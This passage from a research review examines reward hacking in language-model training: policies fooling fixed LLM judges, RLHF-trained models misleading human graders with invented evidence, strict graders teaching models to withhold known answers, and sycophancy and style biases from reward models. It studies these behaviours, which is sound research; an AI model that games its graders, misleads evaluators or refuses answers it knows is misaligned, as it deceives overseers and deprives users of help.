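Wang tested whether the same thing happens with GRPO and a separate judge that does not change during training. The experiments trained two policies, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, against eight judges in 12 pairings, with two to four runs of each pairing. Average accuracy on 200 held-out problems did not rise by more than 4 points at any stage in any pairing. Four points is about one standard error, so small gains remain possible.

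The table shows the seven pairings that used the smaller policy. AUC measures how well the judge separated right from wrong answers before training. The depth of hacking is how far the false acceptance rate then rose towards 100%:

depth = (later rate − starting rate) / (1 − starting rate)

A depth of 0 means no change, and 1 means that the judge accepts every wrong answer.

| Judge | AUC | Answers accepted | Accuracy | Depth of hacking |
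|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.885 | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% | 0.37 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.844 | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% | 0.82 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.842 | 60% → 88% | 33% → 30% | 0.67 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.829 | 59% → 94% | 33% → 21% | 0.85 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.762 | 60% → 91% | 33% → 11% | 0.83 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.759 | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% | 0.99 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.740 | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% | 0.98 |

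Policies tended to hack judges with higher AUC less deeply. Across all 12 pairings, the rank correlation between AUC and depth was −0.69 (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). Within each family, larger judges resisted hacking better, but the three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters ranged from 0.37 to 0.85, so size alone is a poor predictor of resistance.

Accuracy during training was a misleading measure of progress. With the best judge, the smaller policy's accuracy on its training answers rose from 23% to 47%. Those answers were sampled at random, whereas the held-out test used the policy's most likely answer to each problem. Wang checked four pairings at step 50 and found that the policies were mostly just giving the answers that were already their most likely ones more often. Those answers showed no detectable improvement.

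Wang also ran a control with an answer key. The larger policy's held-out accuracy rose by 5.4 points, so the judge had caused that policy's lack of progress. The smaller policy gained 2.2 points, too little to distinguish from zero, so it might not have improved in this short training run with any grader. Still, its accuracy collapsed with the weaker judges but not with the answer key.

An AI agent and Wang read 220 answers that the program had marked wrong but the judges had accepted. In 127 of them, the first error was in the approach, such as a missing step or the wrong operation. Another 54 had an arithmetic slip, like the total of 31 pictures, and 28 misread a quantity. Arithmetic slips were no more common with weak judges than with strong ones.

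### What sets the pace of hacking

Researchers disagree about what determines how fast and how far a policy hacks its judge. One possibility is the judge's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Another is the gap in ability between judge and policy, in which case the judge becomes easier to fool as the policy improves.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) support the gap account in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, writing that the problem worsens "precisely when the judge is weaker than the policy". They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition-style mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. Accuracy peaked at about 73% and then fell, while reward kept rising. Unlike the judges in Zhou's and Wang's experiments, this one produced a clear improvement before the policy learned to exploit it.

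Hacking came faster when the judge was weakened by turning off its reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. This fits both accounts, because weakening a judge both reduces its skill and widens the gap.

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025) also models oversight success as a function of both sides' abilities, using games between an overseer and a stronger opponent. At the same gap in general ability, estimated success rates ranged from 9.4% to 51.7% across four games, so the outcome depends on more than the gap. Unlike in these games, a policy in a training run makes thousands of attempts against the same judge.

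To separate the two accounts, researchers need cases where the better judge has the smaller lead over its policy. Wang chose two such comparisons in advance. In the table, the judge's lead is the log-odds of its AUC minus the log-odds of the policy's starting accuracy. The last column gives the average training step at which the depth of hacking reached 0.5.

| Comparison | Judge | Policy | Judge's lead | Step |
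|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Qwen2.5-3B | 0.5B | 2.40 | 26 |
| 1 | Qwen2.5-7B | 1.5B | 1.49 | 90 |
| 2 | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.5B | 1.76 | 19 |
| 2 | Qwen2.5-3B | 1.5B | 0.99 | 37 |

The gap account predicts that a judge with a larger lead will last at least as long as one with a smaller lead. In both comparisons, the better judge lasted longer despite its smaller lead.

The full set of 12 pairings can't settle the question, however. With only two policies, the lead is the judge's log-odds minus one of two fixed numbers, so it largely rises and falls with the judge's skill. Depth correlated at −0.69 with AUC and −0.30 with the lead, but the interval for the difference ran from −0.95 to 0.00. For speed, the correlations were 0.51 and 0.15, and the interval for the difference also reached zero. The pairings share judges and policies, so these intervals understate the real uncertainty.

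They also don't properly test a judge that is weaker than the policy, which is the case that most concerns Kenton and colleagues. Only one judge was smaller than its policy, and it solved almost as many problems (58.5% compared with 61%). Resolving the dispute will require testing more policies, including some clearly more capable than their judges.

A policy's existing habits matter too. Some training runs collapse onto replies with no content at all, which the judge nevertheless accepts. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, planted several such replies in a policy at different rates and predicted which would spread first from each one's exposure:

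exposure = answers per training step × share of answers with the pattern × judge's false acceptance rate for it

With 256 answers per step, a pattern that appears in 1% of them and that the judge wrongly accepts 75% of the time has an exposure of 1.92 (256 × 0.01 × 0.75). No pattern with a lower exposure spread in the main experiments. In the 12 main runs where a policy exploited the judge, the first pattern to spread always had the highest exposure, but it had the highest false acceptance rate in only six of them.

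Lyu and colleagues also found that a judge can be more accurate on ordinary answers and still be easier to hack. On hard problems, policies exploited a judge with 97.9% accuracy in all three runs. They exploited the model it was built from, which had 93.3% accuracy, in only one run. Both judges were given the correct answers, and the replies that fooled them were crude, so the result may not apply to fluent mistakes.

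### When the graders are people

Wrong answers that fool a language model can also fool people. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to write incorrect mathematics solutions that a smaller model would accept. As training went on, people working under time limits judged these solutions less accurately. The researchers deliberately rewarded wrong answers, so their result does not show that the same thing happens when developers want correct ones.

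In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tried to test that case. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. They trained it with a reward model based on either people's judgements of such arguments or general chat preferences. In another task, a model wrote programs and earned a reward if they passed the two simplest tests. This imitated human graders, who had relied on a few simple tests in a pilot study.

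They then recruited 35 people to grade the reading answers and 10 students to grade the programs. The readers had the passage and three minutes per answer, while the students had ten minutes and could run the programs. None of them knew whether an answer came from before or after training. The table gives their false acceptance rates on questions the model got wrong both times.

| Task and training reward | Before training | After training |
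|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Overall approval rose by 6 to 14 points after training, while correctness barely changed. The trained model invented more believable evidence, defended wrong answers more consistently, and wrote faulty programs that were harder to read. The graders had not become careless. Readers used their full three minutes both before and after training, and students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote more tests for them. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, correctness improved and the wrong answers misled people far less often.

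Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in the code for the reading experiments. The code cut the passages so short that, by their estimate, 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable from the remaining text. The reward models did not receive the passages, so they could score arguments only on how convincing they sounded. The policy therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly. Wen and colleagues responded that limited information is part of realistic human evaluation.

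Chandna and colleagues repaired the version with the general reward model by supplying the full passages, switching to a newer language model and letting it reason before answering. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% along with the reward. When they removed the passages but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance. They say there was no reward hacking even then, because accuracy did not fall. But a rise in reward without a rise in accuracy would still be unearned.

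They did not repeat the human study or fix the other two experiments. Their findings weaken the claim that ordinary RLHF makes models misleading, but people did accept more wrong answers after this training, even when they could read the passages. The flaws also make the reading experiments resemble Zhou's runs with suppressed reasoning. In both, the policy could do little to become more accurate, so it earned more reward mainly by becoming more convincing.

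*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested a shopping assistant whose customers could see only a product's price. Training for immediate customer satisfaction made the assistant more likely to claim that the cheapest product had the feature the customer wanted. When it had no information about the feature, the rate of such claims rose from 20.9% to 84.5%. When its data showed that the feature was missing or unsuitable, the rate rose from 11.8% to 67.9%. The experiment did not measure whether customers believed these claims, but as in the flawed reading experiments, the training rewarded claims that the grader could not check.

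Making the judge stricter can reduce convincing wrong answers, but it can also make a policy withhold correct ones. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) reports that, at the default threshold, policies learned 7 to 19 wrong answers per 100 training questions from each judge's rewards. A stricter threshold cut this to about one, but the policies then withheld 20 to 44 correct answers they could have given per 100 new questions.

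## Right answers that graders reject

The harm from rejecting correct answers depends on whether the policy can decline to answer. If it has to answer every question, the rejections mostly slow its learning. If it can also reply "I don't know", it may learn to do so even when it could answer correctly.

### Correct mathematics marked as wrong

In *TinyV* (2025), Xu, Li and colleagues had a 7-billion-parameter model answer each problem in a large mathematics collection four times. They graded the answers with Prime Verifier, a widely used program that compares results with an answer key. The program marked about 226,000 answers as wrong, but two language models given the key both marked 87,000 of these (38.5%) as right. The researchers checked 200 of the 87,000 by hand and found one mistake. The 38.5% is a share of the rejected answers, so it is not the program's false rejection rate.

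The program failed most often because the answer or the key contained ordinary words. The next most common causes were differences in formatting, followed by differences in notation, such as when one used an interval and the other an inequality.

The researchers then trained policies with GRPO, using eight answers per question. Early in training, the program rejected all eight answers to about 50% of the questions, while the language models rejected all eight for only 35%. So for about 15% of the questions, the policy answered correctly at least once but learned nothing, because the program rejected every answer and all the advantages were zero. False rejections do this most easily on hard questions, where only one of the eight answers may be right.

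As a remedy, Xu and colleagues trained a small judge, also called TinyV, to recheck only the answers that the program rejects. This raised one policy's score on a test of hard-to-grade problems from 58.6% to 68.7%. On three standard tests the changes were smaller, and the score fell in two of six comparisons. The program was known to reject right answers to the training questions, so the benefit would probably be smaller on an ordinary mixture of questions. Because the judge rechecks only rejections, it can't remove false acceptances, and it may add some.

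### Scoring that rewards guessing

Some graders make the opposite error and give no credit for admitting ignorance. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that this grading is why models keep stating plausible falsehoods. If a right answer scores 1 and anything else scores 0, a guess with probability p of being right scores p on average, so guessing beats "I don't know" however small p is. The researchers asked one model three times for Kalai's birthday, requesting a date only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know".

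"Why Language Models Hallucinate" attributes falsehoods partly to scoring and partly to the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text. If 20% of the birthdays in that text appear only once, the paper predicts that the model will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors. Later training could teach the model to abstain on those birthdays, but not if developers select models by accuracy.

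Their remedy is an old one from school examinations, a penalty for wrong answers. If a wrong answer costs t / (1 − t) points, a guess earns on average

p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t)

which is positive only when p is greater than t. A penalty of 1 point makes guessing worthwhile above 50%, 3 points above 75%, and 9 points above 90%. Giving "I don't know" a credit of t, with no penalty for errors, creates the same incentive. They also want each question to state the penalty, so that a model can adjust its caution to the stakes.

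Looking only at accuracy can lead a developer to reject a method that makes a model more reliable. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested four frontier models on 4,326 factual questions. Each model wrote two answers to each question and abstained if it judged them inconsistent. This lowered the accuracy of all four models, GPT-5's from 49% to 42%. When a wrong answer lost one point, the same procedure raised GPT-5's average score from 0.05 to 0.28.

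When the questions stated the penalty, the method improved every model's score at every penalty. But when the penalty was zero, the researchers had the model choose the better of its two answers instead of abstaining, so that improvement came from a different procedure. They also acknowledge that users rarely say how confident they want a model to be.

These experiments concern how developers choose between models and did not train any. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) extends the argument to training with reward models, which learn human raters' preference for confident answers. Whatever the cause, models give little warning of their mistakes. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75.3% of wrong answers had no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones (64.0% against 40.2%), but the difference was too small for hedging to reliably separate right answers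 from wrong ones.

### Paying a model to abstain

Several teams have built credit for abstaining into the reward. TruthRL gives +1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer. *TIAR* (2026) points out that the break-even point, where answering and abstaining earn the same on average, is then always a 50% chance of being right, however hard the questions are. It proposes a reward for abstaining that runs from +1 when all the model's attempts at a question fail to −1 when they all succeed. The break-even point stays at 50%, but the incentive to make the better choice grows with the distance from it. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that a moderate credit for abstaining could reduce wrong answers considerably without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

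Credit for abstaining can also teach a policy to abstain too much. *KARL* (2026) describes how this happens with GRPO. Suppose that six of eight answers to a hard question are wrong and two are "I don't know". With TruthRL's rewards, the mean is −0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each abstention has an advantage of +1.73. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the advantage would be the same for any abstention reward higher than the reward for a wrong answer. Such groups are common early in training, when the policy gets few hard questions right. The policy can then learn to abstain on everything, and it stops learning because all its rewards are equal.

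### Why a judge has to be strict

These methods need a grader that has the right answers. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance studied what happens when a judge replaces it. In 814 runs, they trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". An accepted answer earned 1, a rejected one 0, and "I don't know" 0.5. Each run used 750 questions for training and about 750 others for testing.

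The reference-free judges gave each answer a probability of being correct, and accepted it if this was above a threshold. The formula for a judge's approval rate, with p in place of accuracy, gives the average reward for an answer that has probability p of being right:

p × (1 − false rejection rate) + (1 − p) × false acceptance rate

The table applies this formula to the error rates of one judge, Qwen3.5-9B, on Llama's answers to PopQA, one of the three question sets. The last column gives the value of p above which answering scores more than the 0.5 for "I don't know".

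| Judge's threshold | Answers accepted | False rejection rate | False acceptance rate | Answering pays above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (default) | 80% | 13% | 49% | 3% |
| 0.80 | 64% | 26% | 18% | 57% |
| 0.94 | 49% | 42% | 6% | 85% |
| 0.98 | 37% | 56% | 2% | never |

At the default threshold, the judge accepts so many wrong answers that even a wild guess is worth making. Llama hardly learned to abstain and gave 18 wrong answers per 100 new questions, compared with 11 after training with the answer key. A developer who wants the model to abstain therefore has to raise the threshold.

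At the highest threshold, even an answer that is certainly right earns only 0.44 on average. But that average covers all questions, so the policy can still gain by answering if it can identify those on which the judge is more likely to accept a right answer.

Yue and Vance also kept the judges at the default threshold and raised the credit for "I don't know" to 0.85. The Qwen policy still abstained half as often with the Qwen judge as with the answer key, and gave twice as many wrong answers.

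### Eleven rejected capitals

Among the PopQA training questions, 17 asked for the capital of a former state. Llama answered 12 of them correctly before training, and at the highest threshold the Qwen judge rejected 11 of those answers. It gave "Rome", for the Roman Republic, a probability of 0.96, just below the threshold. The judge can answer most of the questions on which it rejects a right answer. On another set of questions, it rejected many of Llama's right answers, and when it was asked the questions they belonged to, it got 67% right.

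The researchers then wrote new questions about the capitals of 270 former states and 65 present-day ones. Before training, Llama could name 187 of the former capitals and all 65 of the present ones. After training with this judge, it refused to name 98% of those 187 but only 1% of the 65. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it gave the right capital in 94% of the cases it had refused, so training had made it withhold answers it could still produce.

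Three other judges had a similar effect on Llama, which refused 89% to 94% of questions about former capitals. Qwen refused 53% to 82%, depending on the judge. The judges' strictness explains part of these refusals. When graders rejected right answers at random, Llama refused about half of the former-capital questions while abstaining at the same overall rate.

To isolate the cause, Yue and Vance replaced the judge with a fixed copy of its rejections on the training questions. They then changed only the verdicts on the 12 correct answers about former states. The table shows the results for Llama.

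| Rejections copied from | Former-state answers rejected, out of 12 | Known former capitals refused | All new PopQA questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen judge, threshold 0.80 | 0 | 5% | 8% |
| Qwen judge, threshold 0.80 | 12 | 90% | 6% |
| Mistral judge, threshold 0.99 | 0 | 31% | 62% |
| Mistral judge, threshold 0.99 | 4 | 85% | 67% |
| Mistral judge, threshold 0.99 | 8 | 91% | 64% |
| Mistral judge, threshold 0.99 | 12 | 97% | 62% |

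Rejecting 12 correct answers was enough to make the model refuse most of a category, even with a fairly lenient grader. Each row averages only two or three runs, which can differ widely. In the third row, one run refused 9% of the capitals and the other 54%. But in both comparisons, every run in which the grader rejected all 12 answers refused more capitals than any run in which it rejected none.

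The policies also exaggerated differences in their judge's rejection rates. The OLMo judge rejected 84% of Llama's correct capitals for former states and 46% for present-day ones, but the Llama policies trained on its verdicts refused 89% and 5%. This may be because a policy that can tell only which kind of question it faces earns more reward by refusing when the judge accepts less than half the answers of that kind, and by answering when the judge accepts more than half. The policies didn't follow this rule exactly. At its threshold of 0.80, the Qwen judge rejected only 30% of the correct capitals for former states, but its policies refused 42%.

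### What spreads to new questions

Yue and Vance compared the effects of different grading errors on training questions and on new ones. In the table, 0% means an error had no effect on new questions, and 100% means it affected them as much as it did the training questions.

| Grading error | Effect on new questions, relative to training questions |
|---|---|
| Accepting wrong answers chosen by an arbitrary rule | 1% |
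| Accepting wrong answers that other judges tend to reject | 9% |
| Rejecting right answers, as strict judges did | 17–27% |
| Accepting wrong answers if they are long | 67% |
| Rejecting most right answers to certain kinds of question | 77–87% |

A grader's verdict on a single answer affects only what the policy learns about that question, because it contains no pattern that applies elsewhere. If verdicts depend on the kind of question, or on a form of answer such as a long one, the policy can learn that pattern and apply it wherever the same kind or form occurs. This also explains why a rewarded keyword spread in the arithmetic experiments of Egashira and colleagues.

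It also limits what a policy can learn from a well-informed grader. The researchers compared trained policies with a rule applied to the untrained model. The model answered each question 32 times and abstained where its answers agreed least, with the abstention rate set to match the trained policy's. On a scale where a right answer earns 100 and "I don't know" earns 50, policies trained with the answer key scored 0.8 points below the rule, and those trained by a much stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 5.5, scored 0.3 points above it. The graders' knowledge corrected only about one answer in a hundred. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (Yue and Vance, 2026) reports the same pattern, with selecting answers by confidence afterwards working as well as training a model to abstain.

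A grader's preference for one form of answer can even help a model answer correctly. With the OLMo judge, Llama began answering one set of questions in full sentences, and it got about a third of the questions it had previously missed right.

### A loss that the usual figures hide

Developers normally monitor accuracy and abstention rate, and neither reveals that a model has stopped answering one category of question. In the test with the Qwen judge's copied verdicts, the policy that refused 90% of the former-capital questions abstained slightly less overall than the one that refused 5%. The ordinary test questions included only 11 former capitals that Llama knew, so refusing all of them would lower its accuracy by about 1.5 points.

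Strict judges mostly changed which questions the policies refused. At the strictest setting, policies trained with strict judges withheld answers they knew on 25.5 of every 100 new questions, compared with 26.6 for policies that abstained equally often because of random rejections. A majority vote of five judges left the same gap in the model's answers.

The losses extended beyond capitals. After training, Llama refused to answer 83% of the new "In what country is X?" questions that it had previously answered correctly and almost unanimously. It refused 42% when trained with random rejections and 3% when trained with the answer key.

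Yue and Vance recommend counting a judge's rejections by kind of question before training, using answers that the untrained model gives consistently, and breaking down the model's refusals the same way after training. For Llama, the rejection counts predicted fairly well which kinds of question it would refuse most under the strictest judges (a rank correlation of 0.65), but predicted this poorly at the more lenient setting (0.14).

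The evidence comes from small models giving answers of a few words. The researchers built the set of capitals by hand after noticing the judges' rejections but before testing any model on it. Both lost categories come from PopQA. Three smaller models showed a weaker effect. In a first attempt at an open-ended task, judges graded replies to harmless requests, but their rejections did not concentrate on particular categories, so the researchers trained no model on that task. Whether long answers produce similar gaps is still unknown.

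### An answer key that is too strict

Answer keys, like judges, can teach a model to refuse. On NQ-open, another set of factual questions, the answer key accepted only a few wordings and rejected 37% to 39% of the right answers. At that rate, an answer that is certain to be right earns about 0.62 on average, so answering beats "I don't know" only when the model has roughly an 81% chance of being right, compared with 50% under an accurate key.

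These rejections affected all kinds of questions, and the policies learned to refuse in general. Llama abstained on 70% of new questions and scored slightly worse than before training. In four of six Qwen runs, the policy ended up answering "I don't know" to everything, the collapse that *KARL* describes. Unlike the policies that withheld capitals, these four had also lost knowledge. When the researchers blocked "I don't know", the four policies got 4% of new questions right, compared with 26% before training.

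Xu and colleagues found that models trained on math, with no credit for abstaining, learned more slowly when the grader rejected correct answers. The option to abstain lets the policy avoid these rejections, and a strict grader can make that option too attractive.

### The model's own vote as a grader

If a policy hardly carries a grader's knowledge over to new questions, it may not need a knowledgeable grader to learn when to abstain. Yue and Vance tested this by sampling 32 answers to each training question from the untrained model. If at least 20 answers agreed, Yue and Vance used the majority answer as the key. Otherwise, only "I don't know" earned a reward. This method required no judge and no reference answers.

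Across the six combinations of model and question set, policies trained this way scored on average 0.2 points below those trained with the answer key (95% interval from 1.1 below to 0.7 above). None of the 18 runs collapsed. The policies refused to answer about 9% (Qwen) and 11% (Llama) of the former capitals they had known. Scores were still higher with better-informed graders, by 2.0 points over the vote with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and by 3.1 points with a judge that could see the correct answer.

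The exception was Qwen on TriviaQA, where the vote scored 3.4 points below the answer key because the model often repeated the same wrong answer. Its answers were right at least half the time only when 29 or more of the 32 agreed, while the other five combinations needed only 8 to 23 to agree. Requiring 20 to agree therefore rewarded many answers that were probably wrong, and the policy learned to answer almost everything. Two earlier runs that required 27 had matched the answer key.

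The method still needs some labels, because choosing the requirement takes questions with known answers. The judges didn't identify the overconfident model, and a sample of 100 labelled questions put its break-even point anywhere from 15 to 31 agreeing answers.

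## Style, flattery and confidence

Graders also have tastes in wording and tone. A preference for playful metaphors or reassuring openings can affect almost anything a model writes, unlike a mistake about one kind of question.

### The goblin habit

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces one such preference through several of the company's models. In November 2025, after GPT-5.1 launched, staff found that ChatGPT was using "goblin" 175% more often than before and "gremlin" 52% more often, usually in metaphors. Mentions rose further with GPT-5.4, and this time the company checked which settings they came from.

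Users could choose a personality for ChatGPT, and one option, "Nerdy", instructed the model to be playful. Nerdy produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the other responses. OpenAI then compared answers from reinforcement learning that mentioned goblins or gremlins with other answers to the same task. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score the answers that mentioned these creatures higher in 76.2% of the datasets.

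Training applied this reward only when the model had the Nerdy instructions. But as mentions increased under those instructions, they increased by nearly the same proportion without them. The company describes a feedback loop.

1. The grader rewards playful answers.
2. Some of the rewarded answers contain a creature metaphor, so training makes these metaphors more likely along with the playfulness.
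3. The policy mentions creatures more often in the answers it writes during training.
4. Developers reuse some of these answers as examples for a model to imitate.
5. The model that imitates them mentions creatures more readily, which gives later training more such answers to reinforce.

GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did. The examples it had learned to imitate contained many goblins and gremlins, and also overused raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. Most of their mentions of frogs were appropriate.

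The evidence for this account is strong but not experimental. Goblins may have become more common only because they appeared in playful answers that would have scored higher anyway. OpenAI also doesn't report a training run without the Nerdy reward, so it infers the spread to other settings from the parallel growth in mentions.

The company retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. This came too late for GPT-5.5, which was already in training. As a stopgap, developers instructed Codex, the company's coding tool, not to mention such creatures unless "absolutely and unambiguously relevant", as quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*. They also published a command that removes the instruction, for users who like the goblins. The reward served people who chose the Nerdy personality reasonably well,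 because they had asked for playful language, but everyone else got the goblins too.

Filtering works for a habit that developers can find by searching for a word. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found a tendency that a word search would miss: a model can learn to give in to users from neutral preference data, depending on which other model helped generate the data.

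### Length and formatting

Length was one of the first such habits that researchers measured closely. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) used reward models to train 7-billion-parameter models on three tasks: answering general questions (WebGPT), answering technical questions (Stack) and holding conversations (RLCD). They then grouped answers by length and checked how much of the reward gain remained among answers of similar length.

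They also repeated the training with a reward based only on how close an answer came to a target length. Language models imitating human graders compared the resulting answers with answers from before reinforcement learning. The last two columns show how often the trained model won.

| Task | Average length in tokens | Share of reward gain left at similar length | Wins with reward model | Wins with length-only reward |
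|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 → 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack | 203 → 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 59 → 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

The first comparison shows only a correlation, but the second is an experiment in which rewarding length alone produced about the same win rates. The simulated graders may have favoured long answers, but that can't fully explain the result. On WebGPT, the longest of eight answers from the model before that training averaged 141 tokens but won only 48% of comparisons, while the model trained for length won 56% with an average of 118 tokens. Training for length had apparently also made the answers more informative or descriptive.

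The preference for longer answers came mainly from the reward models. When Singhal and colleagues balanced the WebGPT data so that longer answers had no advantage, a new reward model predicted only 52.6% of human choices, down from 61.5%. Guessing would get 50%, so the original model had learned little about those choices apart from length.

Newer methods can still make answers too long. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), ordinary GRPO raised the average length of Qwen3-8B's answers on a chat benchmark from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. Training that rescaled the reward to discourage padding kept the average at 1,178 tokens and raised the benchmark score from 77.2 to 92.8. During this training, answers grew and then shrank, which suggests that some extra length helped early on but later became unnecessary.

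Correcting for length can also bring automated evaluations closer to what people choose. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) cites a length-controlled version of the AlpacaEval benchmark, which had 0.98 agreement with human votes on the LMSYS Arena, up from 0.94 for the original. People may like longer answers, but apparently less than the original benchmark implied.

Penalising length can do damage of its own. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model with this reward:

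reward = reward model's score − λ × number of tokens / 100

They set λ to 0, 4 or 8 and ran each version four times. As λ rose, the average answer shortened from 204 to 170 tokens, and scores on a multiple-choice test did not change. But accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41%, while the model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Accuracy and confidence stayed at their original levels when λ was 0, so the penalty caused the changes.

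Lamparth and colleagues explain this as one bias replacing another. Hedges take up space, so a length penalty discourages them, and reward models tend to give higher scores to the more confident answers that result. The experiment does not show that the greater confidence caused the loss of accuracy. Shorter answers might also have reduced accuracy by leaving the model less text in which to work out the answer.

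They also retested a published correction that removes the relationship between reward and length. Across all the answers to a set of questions, the average strength of the correlation fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But among answers to the same question, four of the five reward models now preferred shorter answers, and in three of them this preference was stronger than their original length preference, whichever direction that had been. GRPO compares only answers to the same question, so it would train on this preference, which doesn't show up in the overall figure. The researchers also surveyed 30 works on correcting reward models, and none reported enough evidence to show that a bias had gone rather than moved elsewhere.

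The causal evidence for formatting comes from experiments by Wang, Zhang and colleagues, in which stronger rewards for headers and lists made policies use more of them. But readers often like lists. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) rewrote answers as lists while trying to keep everything else the same. Reward models disagreed with the majority of three human raters on only about 15% of these pairs, compared with more than half for vague or jargon-filled rewrites. Suppressing lists, vagueness and jargon equally would therefore correct two mistakes but also remove formatting that many users want.

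### Overused words

*Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a verbal tic as a recurring expression that has little to do with what the situation requires. The best-known examples include "delve" and "intricate".

In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) looked for the origin of such words by comparing Llama 3.2-3B before and after its developers trained it on human preferences. Each version continued the first half of each of 9,853 medical abstracts from 2020, before language models were in wide use. The table shows uses per million words.

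| Word | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| nuanced | 0.6 | 51.4 |
| firstly | 2.4 | 119.2 |
| underscore (verb) | 4.3 | 124.9 |

The later version used 814 words significantly more often than the earlier one, and 813 of them more often than the human authors had in the real second halves. But its developers had also trained it to follow instructions, use tools and avoid unsafe answers, so the comparison alone can't prove that human preferences caused the increase.

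Juzek and Ward therefore tested the preferences directly. They generated many versions of the same abstracts and chose 30 pairs of similar length, in which one version contained many of the overused words and the other contained few. They recruited 400 people, mostly in African countries where English is widely used, to imitate the workforce that technology companies often hire. In the 4,039 choices left after excluding careless participants, people preferred the version with more of these words 52.4% of the time.

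A preference this small would be hard for any individual rater to notice, but training can magnify it. In the Bradley–Terry model, winning 52.4% of comparisons corresponds to a lead of 0.096 points. In the earlier example with *DeepSeekMath*'s KL penalty, a bonus of close to that size, 0.1, raised a trait from 10% of answers to 58%. The comparison assumes that the reward model learns the preference exactly and that training reaches its optimum.

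The word "nuanced" was an exception. It had the largest increase of any word, yet people chose the version with more overused words only 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced", compared with 54.5% otherwise. The word may have become conspicuous enough to put readers off. The two versions in each pair could also have differed in sentence structure, and nobody trained a model on these choices. The experiment therefore supports the claim that raters prefer such wording, but it does not show that training on their preferences makes models overuse it.

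It is also unclear whose taste the models have learned. Juzek and Ward note that raters tend to be young and to live in the Global South, while most complaints about "delve" come from the Global North. Almost all the overused words were becoming more common before language models arrived, so the raters may have liked the way younger people write. Or they may have been grading plausibility, skimming unfamiliar text and taking certain words as a sign of quality.

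### Flattery

Sycophancy includes praising users' work too generously, accepting their mistaken claims and abandoning correct answers when they object. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for its origin by analysing 15,000 human choices between pairs of answers, from a dataset Anthropic had used to train reward models. They had GPT-4 compare the answers on 23 features and estimated how each feature affected the choice. Matching the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the best predictors of which answer people chose. However, no feature changed an answer's probability of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, and people also favoured truthful answers.

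The researchers then wrote messages in which a user stated one of 266 common misconceptions. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the user higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. Corrections that explained the mistake usually scored higher than agreement, but for the hardest misconceptions the agreeing answer still scored higher 45% of the time. Human raters also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. The test was severe because each agreeing answer was the one that a similar reward model scored highest out of 4,096 attempts.

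To see how much the grader mattered, Sharma and colleagues had different graders choose from the same 4,096 answers, written by a model instructed to be sycophantic. On the hardest misconceptions, the Claude 2 reward model chose an answer that failed to correct the user about 75% of the time. Even a perfect grader would have done so about 25% of the time, because in those cases no truthful answer was available. The reward model therefore caused many of the bad choices, even though selecting with it reduced sycophancy overall.

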